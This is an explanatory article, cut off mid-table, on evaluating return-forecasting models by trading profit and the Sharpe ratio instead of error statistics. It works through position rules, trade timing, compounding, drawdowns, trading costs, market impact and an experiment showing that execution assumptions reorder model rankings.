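# The Sharpe ratio and cumulative profit and loss as measures of return-forecasting models

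## Why score a return forecast by the money it would make?

A return-forecasting model predicts the percentage change in the price of an asset, such as a share, a bond or a currency, or ranks several assets by their predicted changes. One way to judge such a model is to measure how far its forecasts were from the returns that followed. Another is to calculate what a trader would have earned by acting on the forecasts. The two usual trading scores are cumulative profit and loss, which is the running total of the trader's gains and losses, and the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, usually stated per year. Of two models, the one with smaller errors often makes less money, and economists have argued since at least the 1980s about whether to judge models by error or by profit.

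### Returns, positions and backtests

An asset's return over a period is the change in its price divided by its starting price. A share that rises from 100 to 102 has returned 2%. Its excess return is its return minus that of a riskless asset (in practice a short-term government bill) or a stated benchmark over the same period. If the bill returned 0.5%, the share's excess return was 1.5%.

Over short periods, volatility (the standard deviation of returns) is much larger than the average return. This is the main reason returns are hard to forecast. For example, a share index that gains 5% a year gains an average of about 0.02% per trading day, but it might rise or fall 0.7% on an ordinary day.

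A position is the amount a trader holds in an asset. A long position gains when the price rises. To go short, a trader borrows the asset, sells it and buys it back later, which makes money if the price falls. A trader can therefore make money from a correct forecast of either a rise or a fall. Trading on forecasts requires a position rule, a formula that turns each forecast into a position. The simplest rule is to go long when the forecast is positive and short when it is negative.

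A backtest simulates how a strategy would have traded on past data. It means little on in-sample data, which the modeller used to fit or choose the model, because a flexible enough model can reproduce almost any past. Researchers therefore hold back a later period as out-of-sample data. In *Symphony in the Latent Space*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) forecast five-day returns on Chinese shares. They first fitted models on 2012 to 2014, chose the settings on most of 2015 and tested on 2016, then moved all three periods forward a year. They left a gap of about ten trading days between periods. Without it, a five-day return starting at the end of the fitting period would finish in the next period, so the model would be fitted partly on prices from the data held back to evaluate it.

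### The error-based scores

The mean squared error of a return forecast is the average of (r − f)² over all periods, where r is the return in a period and f is the forecast of it. This number depends mostly on how volatile the asset is, so researchers compare it with the error of a simple benchmark forecast. A common benchmark is the random walk without drift, which always forecasts a return of zero. Out-of-sample R-squared is one minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the benchmark's. A value of 0.01 means that the model's mean squared error is 1% smaller than the benchmark's, and a negative value means that it is larger.

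Two other scores ignore the scale of the forecast. Directional accuracy is the share of periods in which the forecast and the return have the same sign. The information coefficient is the correlation between forecasts and realised returns, either over time for one asset or across many assets on one date.

Good values of these scores look unimpressive to anyone used to other kinds of forecasting. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, cites a review that puts typical directional accuracy in financial forecasting between 55% and 60%, and shows how little R-squared this leaves room for. Suppose a model calls the direction correctly with probability p, and suppose that its being right has nothing to do with how large the move turns out to be. With probability p the return is a move of the usual size in the forecast direction, and otherwise it is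 a move of that size the other way. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is therefore only (2p − 1) times the usual size. The R-squared of such a forecast depends on its square:

R² = κ(2p − 1)²

Here κ is a constant that depends on the shape of the return distribution. It is about 0.64 for normally distributed returns, and Zhang estimates 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Using Zhang's estimate, the formula gives an R-squared of about 0.0055 at 55% accuracy and about 0.022 at 60%.

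That is the value for a perfectly scaled forecast. Zhang also simulated forecasts that always predict a move of ordinary size, and these often had a negative R-squared even though they predicted direction better than chance. (Under the same assumptions, the R-squared of such a forecast is κ(4p − 3), which is negative when the model is right less than three-quarters of the time.) Even the perfectly scaled forecasts sometimes had a negative R-squared, when their correct predictions happened to fall in quiet periods. So a model with a negative R-squared may still predict direction better than chance.

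### How a smaller error can lose money

Wu and colleagues give an example in which Google shares return 2% and Facebook shares return 4%. Forecast A is −1% for both, and forecast B is +20% for Google and +40% for Facebook. The table adds a forecast of zero and is based on a trader who puts equal money into each share, going long if the forecast is positive and short if it is negative.

| Forecast | Google | Facebook | Mean squared error (squared percentage points) | Profit |
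|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1% | −1% | 17 | −3% |
| B | +20% | +40% | 810 | +3% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0% |

Forecast A has a much smaller error than Forecast B but loses money, because it puts the trader short in two rising shares. Forecast B is exactly ten times the actual returns, so it gets the signs and the ordering of the shares right. Squared error penalizes the wrong scale heavily, but the scale doesn't affect a trader who looks only at the sign.

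The same thing can also happen over longer records. In a teaching exercise, The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* compares two artificial forecasts over 100 observations. The first has a mean squared error of 11 and the second about 44,600. The Pesaran–Timmermann test, a standard test, checks whether forecasts predict direction better than chance. The first forecast scores 0.75, which is indistinguishable from guessing, while the second scores 10.05, which is very strong evidence of skill.

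### Leitch and Tanner's evidence

The best-known evidence from real forecasts comes from *Economic Forecast Evaluation* (Leitch and Tanner, 1991). Leitch and Tanner asked why profit-maximising firms buy professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by root mean squared error or mean absolute error. They answered that these statistics may have little to do with how profitable a forecast is.

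Leitch and Tanner tested whether forecasts with smaller errors make more money by computing the profits from trading on forecasts of the interest rate on Treasury bills, the short-term debt of the US government. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997) adopted a rule much like one of theirs in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, in which a trader buys one contract if the price is forecast to rise, sells one if it is forecast to fall, and otherwise does not trade. In Leitch and Tanner's tests, the correlation between profit and root mean squared error was not significant, and it often had the wrong sign, so that larger errors went with larger profits. Directional accuracy, however, correlated significantly with profit. They concluded that, if the result held up, least-squares regression, which fits a model by minimising squared error, might be the wrong tool for many studies of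 economic behaviour.

Roughly the pattern that Leitch and Tanner found would appear even among forecasters with no skill. *Economic evaluation of financial forecasting*, a City University thesis, calculates how profit would correlate with directional accuracy and with squared error in a market where returns are independent normal draws around zero and no forecast earns anything on average. In any one period, the profit from a long-or-short rule is the size of the move, positive if the direction was right and negative if it was wrong. Direction is therefore part of profit, and the correlation between them is 0.80 whatever the forecast. The correlation between profit and squared error is never stronger than −0.56, and for a forecast from a 100-period moving average it is −0.002. These correlations are period by period, whereas a root mean squared error summarises a whole record.

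The thesis also has a result that partly supports using squared error. If returns are normally distributed, the linear forecast with the smallest expected squared error also has the largest expected profit. Every positive multiple of that forecast has the same expected profit, because the multiplication doesn't change the forecast's sign. Profit therefore depends on error nonlinearly, and a linear correlation can miss most of the relationship.

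Later comparisons mostly agree with Leitch and Tanner, but none is conclusive. Dorfman and McIntosh took three sources of quarterly hog-price forecasts and, from 1977 to 1992, traded one contract each quarter on whichever source had done best over the previous year. Picking the source by mean squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, picking it by past profit earned $669, and picking it by past profit less an allowance for risk earned up to $911. But the quarterly profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 or more, so each 64-quarter average is uncertain by about $250, and the gap between $341 and $669 could well be luck.

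*Forecasting US Bond Returns* (Arnold, 2014) summarises a comparison in bond futures in which the model with the more stable coefficients made less money than its rival. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) reports that, across 45 currency pairs, profit correlated more strongly with directional accuracy than with the size of the error. It also warns that a correct direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. A currency trader also earns or pays the difference between two interest rates, so a correctly forecast rise can be too small to cover the cost of holding the position.

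### Judging a forecast by the decision it serves

In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, Granger and Pesaran (2000) argue more generally that people want forecasts in order to make decisions, so the evaluation of a forecast should start from the decision. They note that weather forecasters had long worked this way, while standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

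Their basic case has two possible states of the world and two possible actions. As an invented example, suppose that a share will either rise by 2% or fall by 1%, and that a trader can buy it or stay out. Buying pays on average if the probability of a rise is above one third. Forecast probabilities of 40% and 90% therefore both lead to buying, although they are far apart, while 30% and 40% lead to different actions. A trading cost of 0.5% raises the threshold to one half, so the forecast of 40% no longer justifies buying. The value of the forecast thus depends on the payoffs and the trading cost, which an error statistic computed from the forecasts and outcomes alone does not include.

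Granger and Pesaran also connect market-timing tests in finance with the Kuipers score from meteorology. The Kuipers score is the share of actual rises that a model forecast correctly minus the share of falls that it wrongly forecast as rises. Unlike plain directional accuracy, it doesn't reward a model for predicting a rise every day. In a market that rises on 55 days out of 100, such a model has a directional accuracy of 55% and a Kuipers score of zero.

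The value of a given accuracy also differs between markets. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated a year of daily trading in 1988 corn and soybean futures, with forecasts that were right a chosen percentage of the time and a cost of $50 for each purchase and sale. For a trader with very little aversion to risk, forecasts with 55% accuracy were worth about −$1,700 in corn and +$6,400 in soybeans. A trading score can show this difference even though the directional accuracy is the same.

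A compromise is to weight each directional call by the size of the move that followed. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* recommends this kind of loss function as a complement to squared error, partly because a single extreme forecast affects it less.

### The case for scoring the forecast alone

Statisticians have a good argument for using squared error instead, which requires no rule for turning forecasts into positions. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. Squared error has the matching property, called consistency, for forecasts of an average. The expected squared error equals the variance of the return plus the squared difference between the forecast and the true expected return. The variance is the same for every forecaster, so forecasters can improve their expected score only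 by moving closer to the true expected return.

Profit from a long-or-short rule does not measure whether a forecast is the right size. If the true expected return is 2%, forecasts of 0.1%, 2% and 40% all earn the same profit, because all three are positive and lead to the same trade. The size of the forecast doesn't matter to a trader who always holds one contract, but a trader who borrows heavily because of the 40% forecast may be ruined, even if the model has an excellent trading record.

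However, different consistent loss functions can rank the same models differently. Patton examines this problem for models that are wrong in some respect, rely on imprecise estimates, or use different information from one another. Nearly every return-forecasting model fits that description.

Luck affects both profit and statistical measures of forecast accuracy. Wu and colleagues point out that a forecaster guessing at random on 100 coin tosses has about a 40% chance of being right more than 51% of the time. Zhang's simulations show that squared errors are noisy too. Because volatility varies over time, profit also depends on when a forecast is right, which Dorfman and McIntosh note can matter more than how often it is right. A mediocre model that happened to be short during a crash can score higher on profit than a better model for years.

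A trading score also depends as much on the position rule as on the forecasts, and different trading scores can rank models differently. In Wu and colleagues' backtest, a model built from decision trees had a higher information coefficient than a linear model (0.067 against 0.029) and about twice the simulated profit (0.39 against 0.19), but a slightly lower Sharpe ratio (4.45 against 4.79). Dorfman and McIntosh regard the dependence on the trading rule as an advantage, since a forecast is worth different amounts to people who use it differently. They concede that it makes results harder to compare across studies than mean squared errors, and suggest that academics agree on a standard rule for trading a single contract.

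## How does a series of forecasts become a profit-and-loss curve?

A cumulative profit-and-loss curve shows the balance of a simulated trading account over time. In each period, the model makes a forecast, a rule converts it into a position, and the simulated trader takes that position at some later price. The asset's return then determines the position's profit or loss. The researcher subtracts trading costs and adds the result to a running total. The researcher also chooses the position rule, the trade price and the assumed costs, and these choices can turn a profit into a loss with the same forecasts.

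### From forecast to position

Let w be the position as a share of the trader's capital, so that w = 1 means fully invested and w = −1 means fully short. If the asset returns r, the trader earns w × r before costs. The long-or-short rule (the sign rule) always sets w to 1 or −1. A proportional rule sets w to the forecast times a constant, so the trader takes larger positions on larger forecasts.

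The table applies these rules to four invented forecasts. The proportional trader takes a position equal to their capital when the forecast is 1%, so a forecast of 2% requires borrowing to take a position twice that size. The last column uses the same rule but caps the position at 100% of capital.

| Period | Forecast | Return | Profit, sign rule | Profit, proportional rule | Profit, proportional with cap |
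|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1% | +1% | +1% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| 2 | +2% | −1% | −1% | −2% | −1% |
| 3 | −0.5% | −2% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| 4 | +0.2% | +1% | +1% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| Total | | | +3% | −0.7% | +0.3% |

Three of the four forecasts have the right sign, which is enough for the sign rule to make money. The proportional trader loses money by betting most on the one wrong forecast and only 10% and 20% on two of the correct ones. A cap on borrowing brings that total back above zero. All three totals depend on the trading rule as well as the forecasts, so none is the forecasts' true profit. Unlike the sign rule, the proportional rule penalizes a model whose largest forecasts are wrong.

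Proportional positions also depend on how large a model's outputs are. *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization* (2026) points out that a model whose outputs are near the maximum takes larger positions than one whose outputs are near zero, so its gains and losses are larger regardless of how good its forecasts are. The paper therefore divides each model's positions by their average size in an earlier period. The proportional trader in the table has an average position of 0.7, and dividing by it would turn the trader's 0.7% loss into a 1% loss.

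Assets differ in volatility as well. Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, compared 16 kinds of model on futures, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a later date. Each model gave a signal s between −1 and 1, and the position was

w = s × (target volatility ÷ the asset's recent volatility)

with a target of 10% a year. A bond contract with a volatility of 5% thus gets a position twice the size of the signal, and an oil contract with a volatility of 40% gets a quarter. Without this step, profits would come mostly from whichever assets moved most.

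When a model forecasts many assets at once, researchers usually rank them, buy the top fifth or tenth and short the bottom fifth or tenth in equal amounts. The profit depends on the difference between the two groups' returns, and a move in the whole market largely cancels out. If the four rows of the table were four shares on one day, a trader who bought the share with the highest forecast and shorted the one with the lowest would gain 1% of the amount on each side, because the bought share fell by 1% and the shorted share by 2%. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) observes that papers on prediction often postpone the portfolio problem in this way.

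Investing the same amount in every trade ignores any information the size of a forecast gives about the size of the return. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Learning Framework for Pricing Financial Instruments*, checked this on 2,438 Chinese shares by putting one dollar into each, long or short. The average profit was about 0.45% per dollar when they traded every share and about 1.2% when they traded only the quarter with the largest forecasts.

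Mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, uses forecasts of both return and risk. It picks the positions with the highest expected return after a penalty for variance. For a single asset the answer is

w = f ÷ (γσ²)

where f is the forecast excess return, σ is the volatility and γ measures the trader's dislike of risk. With several assets the correlations matter too, and this can make the rule fragile. If two shares nearly always move together and the model forecasts 1.0% for one and 1.1% for the other, the calculation can call for a huge long position in one and a huge short position in the other. A small forecasting error then becomes a large loss, which is why practitioners usually limit position sizes.

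Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran the same forecasts through two simulators. In the simple one, positions were proportional to the forecasts and included short positions, which they say the Chinese market did not allow. The realistic one used Markowitz's method, hedged market exposure with futures and allowed for limited liquidity. Their best model had a Sharpe ratio of 9.75 in the simple simulator and 3.67 in the realistic one. The models' ranking also changed. A model that used news and the links between companies rose from last of eight in the simple simulator to fourth in the realistic one, while the Sharpe ratio of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fell from 6.39 to 0.07. Since the simulators differ in several ways, the results don't show which difference mattered most.

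The paper's printed formula for profit and loss adds up forecast minus return, which is a sum of forecast errors. Under this formula, a forecast of +1% followed by a return of −5% would count as a gain of 6%. The published profits come from the simulators, but anyone who programmed the printed formula would get meaningless results.

A position rule can also produce the same trading record as using no model at all. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) uses a rule that puts all the investor's money into shares when a model forecasts a positive excess return and into a riskless asset otherwise. One model forecasts the historical average, which was positive in every month, so the rule always chose shares and the trading record is identical to buying and holding the index.

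*Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) tests a trading strategy that bets on a reversal, going short when the forecast is positive and long when it is negative. The strategy lost between 41% and 50% a year, with Sharpe ratios between −0.44 and −0.62, even though the paper's models forecast better than simpler ones. Before costs, the opposite positions would have had Sharpe ratios of +0.44 to +0.62, so the losses reflect the trading rule more than the forecasts. The paper takes them as evidence that better forecasts do not automatically make money.

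The same problem arises in prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) applied several betting rules to 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models and concluded that how a trader turns probabilities into position sizes strongly affects returns.

### When the trade happens

A trader cannot act on a forecast before the data behind it exist. If a model uses Monday's closing price, the earliest possible trade is at Monday's close, and Tuesday morning is more realistic. A simulation that credits the trader with Monday's return uses a price that was not available when the trade had to be made. With this error, a model that repeats the latest daily return as its forecast for the next day would appear to be right every day, because each forecast would be scored against the return it copied.

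Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues multiply the position at the end of one day by the return over the next, which assumes that the trader can calculate the signal from a closing price and trade at that same price. Wu, Zhang and colleagues measure returns from one opening price to the next. Their news articles had reliable dates but unreliable times, so they didn't use an article until the next trading day.

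The profit-and-loss curve also depends on the hours during which the trader holds the position. In *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation*, Tan, Zanoria and colleagues (2026) report a Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 on nine funds that track sectors of the US share market, counting only returns between the opening and the close. They note that broad share indices earn almost nothing during those hours. A buy-and-hold investor also earns overnight returns, so a fair benchmark for this strategy would have to exclude them.

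### Adding or compounding

Once each period has a return R, after costs, there are two ways to total them:

Added total = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Compounded total = (1 + R₁)(1 + R₂) … (1 + R_T) − 1

Adding the returns gives the total for a trader who stakes the same amount in every period, taking out gains and replacing losses, while compounding them gives the total for one who leaves everything in the account. The difference is tiny in the worked example. The sign trader makes 3.00% with added returns and 3.01% with compounded returns, and the proportional trader loses 0.70% and 0.72%, respectively.

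The added and compounded curves diverge when returns are larger. A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% adds up to zero, but it turns $100 into $75. Volatility reduces the compound growth rate by roughly half the variance. The reduction is about 0.5 percentage points a year at an annual volatility of 10%, and about 8 points at 40%. An added curve can also fall below −100% and later recover, whereas a trader with a fixed amount of capital would have gone bankrupt.

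A third method adds up ln(1 + R), the logarithm of each period's growth. If the logarithms add up to L, the compounded total is e^L − 1. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that scored portfolios this way. Teams chose weights for 100 shares and funds every four weeks, and the scoring formula applied the same weights on every day of the four weeks. The weights of real holdings drift as prices move, so the formula is equivalent to each team trading back to its chosen weights every day at no cost.

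The added total is useful for comparing models because a given percentage gain counts equally whenever it occurs. The compounded total is closer to what an investor would have ended up with. A chart should be labeled as added or compounded, because the same returns can produce a straight line in the first and a steep curve in the second.

### Reading the curve

The end of the curve gives the total gain, and its path shows when the trader made or lost money. A drawdown is the fall from the highest point so far. For a compounded account worth W today, with a previous peak of M, the drawdown is 1 − W/M. An account that has fallen by 50% must double to recover. On an added curve, researchers usually state the drawdown in percentage points of the fixed stake. In the worked example, the sign trader's curve falls from +1% to zero and then reaches a new high, while the proportional trader's curve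 falls from +0.1% to −1.9% and does not return to its earlier peak.

Ranking models by drawdown can reverse their ranking by total profit. In Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues' backtest, the most profitable model grew by 26% a year, and its ratio of growth to worst drawdown was 1.15, which implies a worst drawdown of about 23%. A related model grew by 19% a year with a worst drawdown of 11.8%. But the worst drawdown is a single event, and a longer record has more chances to include a bad one, so comparing worst drawdowns across records of different lengths favors the shorter one.

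The curve also shows whether the profit depends on a few periods. The sign trader in the example made two of its three percentage points of profit in period 3. A curve that is flat for years apart from one jump is weak evidence of steady forecasting skill, even if it ends high. Recalculating the profit without the best few periods is an easy check.

Leverage (trading with borrowed money) can make one curve look better than another even when the forecasts are equally good. If the curve is a sum of returns, doubling every position doubles the total. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues rescale every curve to a volatility of 10% before plotting it, which removes most of this effect.

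A percentage return also depends on the capital base, the amount the profit is divided by. Suppose a trader buys $100 of shares, shorts $100 of others and makes $2. The profit is 2% of the long side, 1% of the long and short positions combined, or 5% of the deposit if the broker requires $40.

The start date and the axis can matter even more. Makridakis and colleagues plot the performance of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, against the S&P 500 three times. Berkshire's compound return was about 10 percentage points a year higher than the index's from 1965 to 2022 and 15.64 points higher from 1965 to 2002, but there was no meaningful difference from 2003 to 2022.

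The yearly returns in Berkshire Hathaway's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) provide a check on this. One dollar invested at the end of 2002 grew to $6.43 in Berkshire and $6.49 in the index by the end of 2022. The two were that close only because Berkshire gained 4.0% in the last year while the index lost 18.1%. A chart ending in 2021 would show $6.18 for Berkshire and $7.93 for the index, and one ending in 2025 would show $10.36 and $12.08.

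A linear axis would make it hard to see that Berkshire stopped growing faster than the index after 2002. One dollar in Berkshire at the end of 1964 became roughly $5,900 by the end of 2002 and $37,900 by the end of 2022, so the 38 years of outperformance would fill only the bottom sixth of the chart. Berkshire's line would seem to pull away from the index fastest after 2002. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, the gap between the lines would be about as wide in 2022 as in 2002.

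Makridakis and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change, including imitators, the growing size of Buffett's portfolio and low interest rates, and they see it as a sign that markets have become more efficient. The returns alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Makridakis and colleagues also split the record after the returns were known. Choosing the dividing year afterwards can produce a sharper contrast than chance alone usually would between two periods fixed in advance.

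### Turnover and trading costs

Turnover is the value traded in a period as a share of capital. With several assets, it is the sum of the absolute changes in their positions. A common way to charge for trading, which *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) uses, is

net return = gross return − (turnover × cost per unit traded)

Trading costs are usually stated in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A strategy with a gross excess return of 10% a year and a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0. If it trades 50% of its capital a day at a cost of 5 basis points, it loses 0.5 × 0.05% = 0.025% of its capital a day to costs, or 6.3% over 252 trading days. This reduces the excess return to 3.7%. A steady cost hardly changes the volatility, so the Sharpe ratio falls to about 0.37.

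The break-even cost is the cost per unit traded at which the net profit is zero. Here it is 10% divided by a yearly turnover of 126 times capital, or about 7.9 basis points. Researchers who report it don't have to guess the true cost, and readers can compare it with their own trading costs.

Turnover has more than one definition. A trader who sells shares worth 50% of capital and buys others with the proceeds has traded 100% of capital, but many papers call this 50% one-way turnover. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) reports one-way turnover but calculates break-even costs from the full amount traded. If the 50% in the example were one-way, the yearly cost would be 12.6% and the Sharpe ratio about −0.26.

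*Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026) counts a turnover of 200% in the first month, when the trader builds the long and short sides from nothing. In later months, it counts both the trades prompted by new forecasts and those that correct for drift in the value of existing holdings.

The most basic cost is the spread between the price at which a trader can buy and the lower price at which they can sell. Each trade costs about half the spread, plus commission. *Quantum Stochastic Walks for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) cites institutional estimates for a purchase and later sale combined of 5 to 15 basis points for shares in large companies and 15 to 30 for smaller ones. Futures are much cheaper to trade. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues put the typical cost at 1 basis point or less.

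A break-even cost therefore means little unless it is compared with the actual cost of trading that asset. In the backtest, lumber and oat contracts had break-even costs above 20 basis points, but they are thinly traded and expensive to trade. Two-year US government bond futures had a very small break-even cost, but they are among the cheapest contracts to trade.

Trading costs change a ranking more when the models trade different amounts. *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios* (2026) tested which models had Sharpe ratios statistically indistinguishable from the best. Seven did before costs. At 20 basis points, only three remained at the 90% confidence level, and a linear model dropped out because it traded so much each day. In Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues' study, the order of the leading models barely changed between zero and 5 basis points. The top three had almost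 the same turnover, so costs reduced their returns by similar amounts.

In *AEL* (2026), which tests software agents that allocate a portfolio, the main system's Sharpe ratio fell gradually from 2.13 with free trading to about 1.9 at costs of 5 basis points, 1.7 at 10 and 1.3 at 20. The three figures with costs are approximate because they rely on average turnover. Half of the trading tests in the papers that *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) audited deducted no costs.

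Averaging break-even costs can mislead. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) ranked shares with eleven model variants and found that ten lost money before costs on the combined record. The other broke even at 0.49 basis points, far below any realistic cost. Averaging the break-even costs of separate tests would have given 1.6 to 5.0 basis points, but that average leaves out the tests that lost money before costs, which were between eight and eleven of every twenty.

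Because of trading costs, the most accurate forecast for the next day may not be the most useful. If buying and selling costs 10 basis points, a forecast worth 8 basis points that expires after a day loses money, but one worth only 1 basis point a day is profitable if it stays valid for 60 days. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* makes the same point, that a weak but persistent signal can support a large position held for a long time, while the spread cancels the profit from a stronger, short-lived one.

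### Market impact and capacity

A large order also moves the price against the trader. Researchers have long suspected that this market impact grows with the square root of the order's size, and Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the idea on every account that traded liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between 2012 and 2019. They grouped runs of purchases or sales by the same trader into single large orders and fitted the formula

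price move ÷ daily volatility = c × (order size ÷ daily volume)^δ

to 2,299 sets of share data. The average δ was 0.489, and simulations suggested that the small gap from one half came from the estimation method. The average c was 0.842.

For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, an order equal to 1% of the day's volume would move the price by 0.842 × 2% × √0.01, or about 17 basis points. An order four times as large would move it by about 34 basis points. The impact cost per share would roughly double, and with four times as many shares, the total cost would be eight times as large.

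Every strategy therefore has a capacity, a size beyond which more money reduces its profit. Suppose a forecast earns 17 basis points per dollar traded in that share, and the trader pays the full impact on the whole order. (This overstates the cost, because the early part of an order gets a better price.) The trade breaks even at 1% of daily volume. Under the square-root formula, dollar profit is greatest at four-ninths of that size, where impact takes two-thirds of the gross gain. A profit curve in percentages doesn't show any of this unless the researcher fixes the amount of capital and models the impact. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did both in their realistic simulator, starting with 50 million yuan.

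*Feasibility-First Satellite Integration in Robust Portfolio Architectures* (2026) argues that market impact hardly restricts a small portfolio in liquid assets, and that spreads and fixed costs matter more.

### An experiment on execution

Costs and delays would matter less for comparing models if they lowered every score by a similar amount. Xue (2026) tested whether they do in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* by running twelve trading policies on the same artificial price paths under six sets of execution rules. Five policies took their signals from large language models, and the other seven were standard methods such as buy-and-hold, momentum (buying what has recently risen) and random allocation. Each run started with $100,000 and allowed 12 decisions.

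Under the near-ideal rules, every order filled at once and in full, close to the current price. The default rules delayed each order by one time step and capped it at 5% of the volume traded in that step. For a purchase, the price paid was

closing price × (1 + half the spread + 0.02% + κ × share of volume + 0.1 × price range)

where κ sets the strength of market impact and the price range is the gap between the high and low in that step, divided by the closing price. For a sale, the trader received a price lower by the same proportion. The four remaining settings widened the spread to 20 basis points, lengthened the delay to three steps, lowered the cap to 1% of volume, or did all of these and doubled κ. There were ten random paths for each of three kinds of market (calm, highly volatile and prone to sudden jumps), which makes 2,160 runs. Xue added 302 more to measure how much the language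 models' answers varied, for a total of 2,462.

Xue compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the volatile market, which had only two assets, tau between the near-ideal and default rankings by Sharpe ratio was 0.21, meaning that 26 of the 66 pairs of policies changed order. For rankings by total return, tau was 0.70, so about 10 pairs changed order. In the calm market, tau was 0.82 for the Sharpe ratio and 0.97 for total return.

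The Sharpe ratio is more sensitive than total return to a one-step delay, which changes which returns the trader earns, because its denominator is the standard deviation of only 12 returns. For example, suppose that six returns are 0% and six are 2%. The mean and standard deviation are both 1%, so their ratio is 1. If one of the zeros becomes −3% and one of the 2% returns becomes 5%, the returns still add up to 12%, but the standard deviation rises to 1.87% and the ratio drops to 0.53. A change like this would hardly affect a ranking by total return but could change a ranking by Sharpe ratio a lot.

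The leading policies' nearly equal scores also mattered. Under the near-ideal rules, the top three had Sharpe ratios of 11.07, 10.95 and 10.90, each with a margin of error of about 2 or more. The scores are so high because Xue annualised very short records. The top five under these rules were all standard methods. Under the default rules, every language-model policy rose by between two and seven places, and four of them entered the top five. Either table alone would seem to show that one kind of policy trades better, but Xue stresses that neither table establishes this.

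Turnover is part of the explanation. In the volatile market, agreement rose to 0.67 when Xue ranked policies only against others with similar turnover. Slower execution can help a policy that trades too much. One language-model policy earned 5.0% under the near-ideal rules and 7.6% under the default rules. Xue suggests that the default rules blocked some of the costly rebalancing, so the higher return does not necessarily reflect better decisions.

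The 0.21 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. This overlaps the calm market's interval of 0.48 to 0.94, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that rankings are less stable in volatile markets. The result may also be specific to such small tests. With a slightly different set of 11 policies in the volatile market, agreement rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten. When the seven standard policies traded on real prices of eight funds and bitcoin, agreement between the near-ideal and stressed rankings ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Longer tests helped less predictably. With nine policies, agreement was 0.44 after 12 steps, 0.83 after 30, 0.39 after 60 and 0.89 after 120.

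The benchmark's return also depends on the set-up. Xue's buy-and-hold policy started with cash, so it incurred costs to build its position. When it started already invested, its return was 2.5 percentage points higher on average under the harshest rules, which would make every active policy look worse by comparison.

A researcher cannot correct a ranking afterwards by subtracting an estimated cost from each score. In Xue's data, a policy's own costs and share of completed orders explained less than 2% of the variation in how far it moved up or down the ranking, because its rank also depended on how the other policies fared. Xue recommends rerunning all the policies under at least one other plausible set of execution rules and reporting how closely the rankings agree.

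## How is the Sharpe ratio computed, and which conventions change it?

The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of excess returns. Doubling every position doubles the cumulative profit but leaves the ratio unchanged, so it can compare models that trade on different scales. However, researchers calculate it in several ways, and the same trades can have a ratio of 1.4 under one convention and 3.2 under another.

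### Sharpe's two definitions

The economist William Sharpe introduced the ratio in 1966 to rate mutual funds and called it the reward-to-variability ratio. If R is the fund's return in each period, r is the riskless rate and sd stands for standard deviation, the original definition is

S = (mean(R) − r) ÷ sd(R)

In 1994 Sharpe replaced the fixed rate with the return B on a benchmark, which can change from one period to the next:

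S = mean(R − B) ÷ sd(R − B)

If the benchmark is a constant riskless rate, the definitions give the same answer, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a standard deviation.

R − B is the return on a strategy that requires no investment. As Sharpe explains in *Morningstar's Performance Measures*, the trader borrows at a short-term interest rate and puts the money into the fund. What remains after the trader pays the interest is the reward for taking the risk. A fund that returns 5% when Treasury bills also pay 5% has earned its investors nothing for their risk.

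The CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* describes the original Sharpe ratio as a forecasting tool that compares the reward an investor can expect from a risky asset with that from a riskless one. Expected returns can't be observed, and Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, quotes Sharpe's admission in 1966 that "the predictions cannot be obtained in any satisfactory manner", so past returns have to be used instead. The ratio from a backtest is therefore an estimate of the expected ratio, and on a short record it can be far from the true value.

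### A worked example

The table shows six invented monthly returns, in percent.

| Month | Strategy return | Riskless return | Excess return | Distance from mean | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
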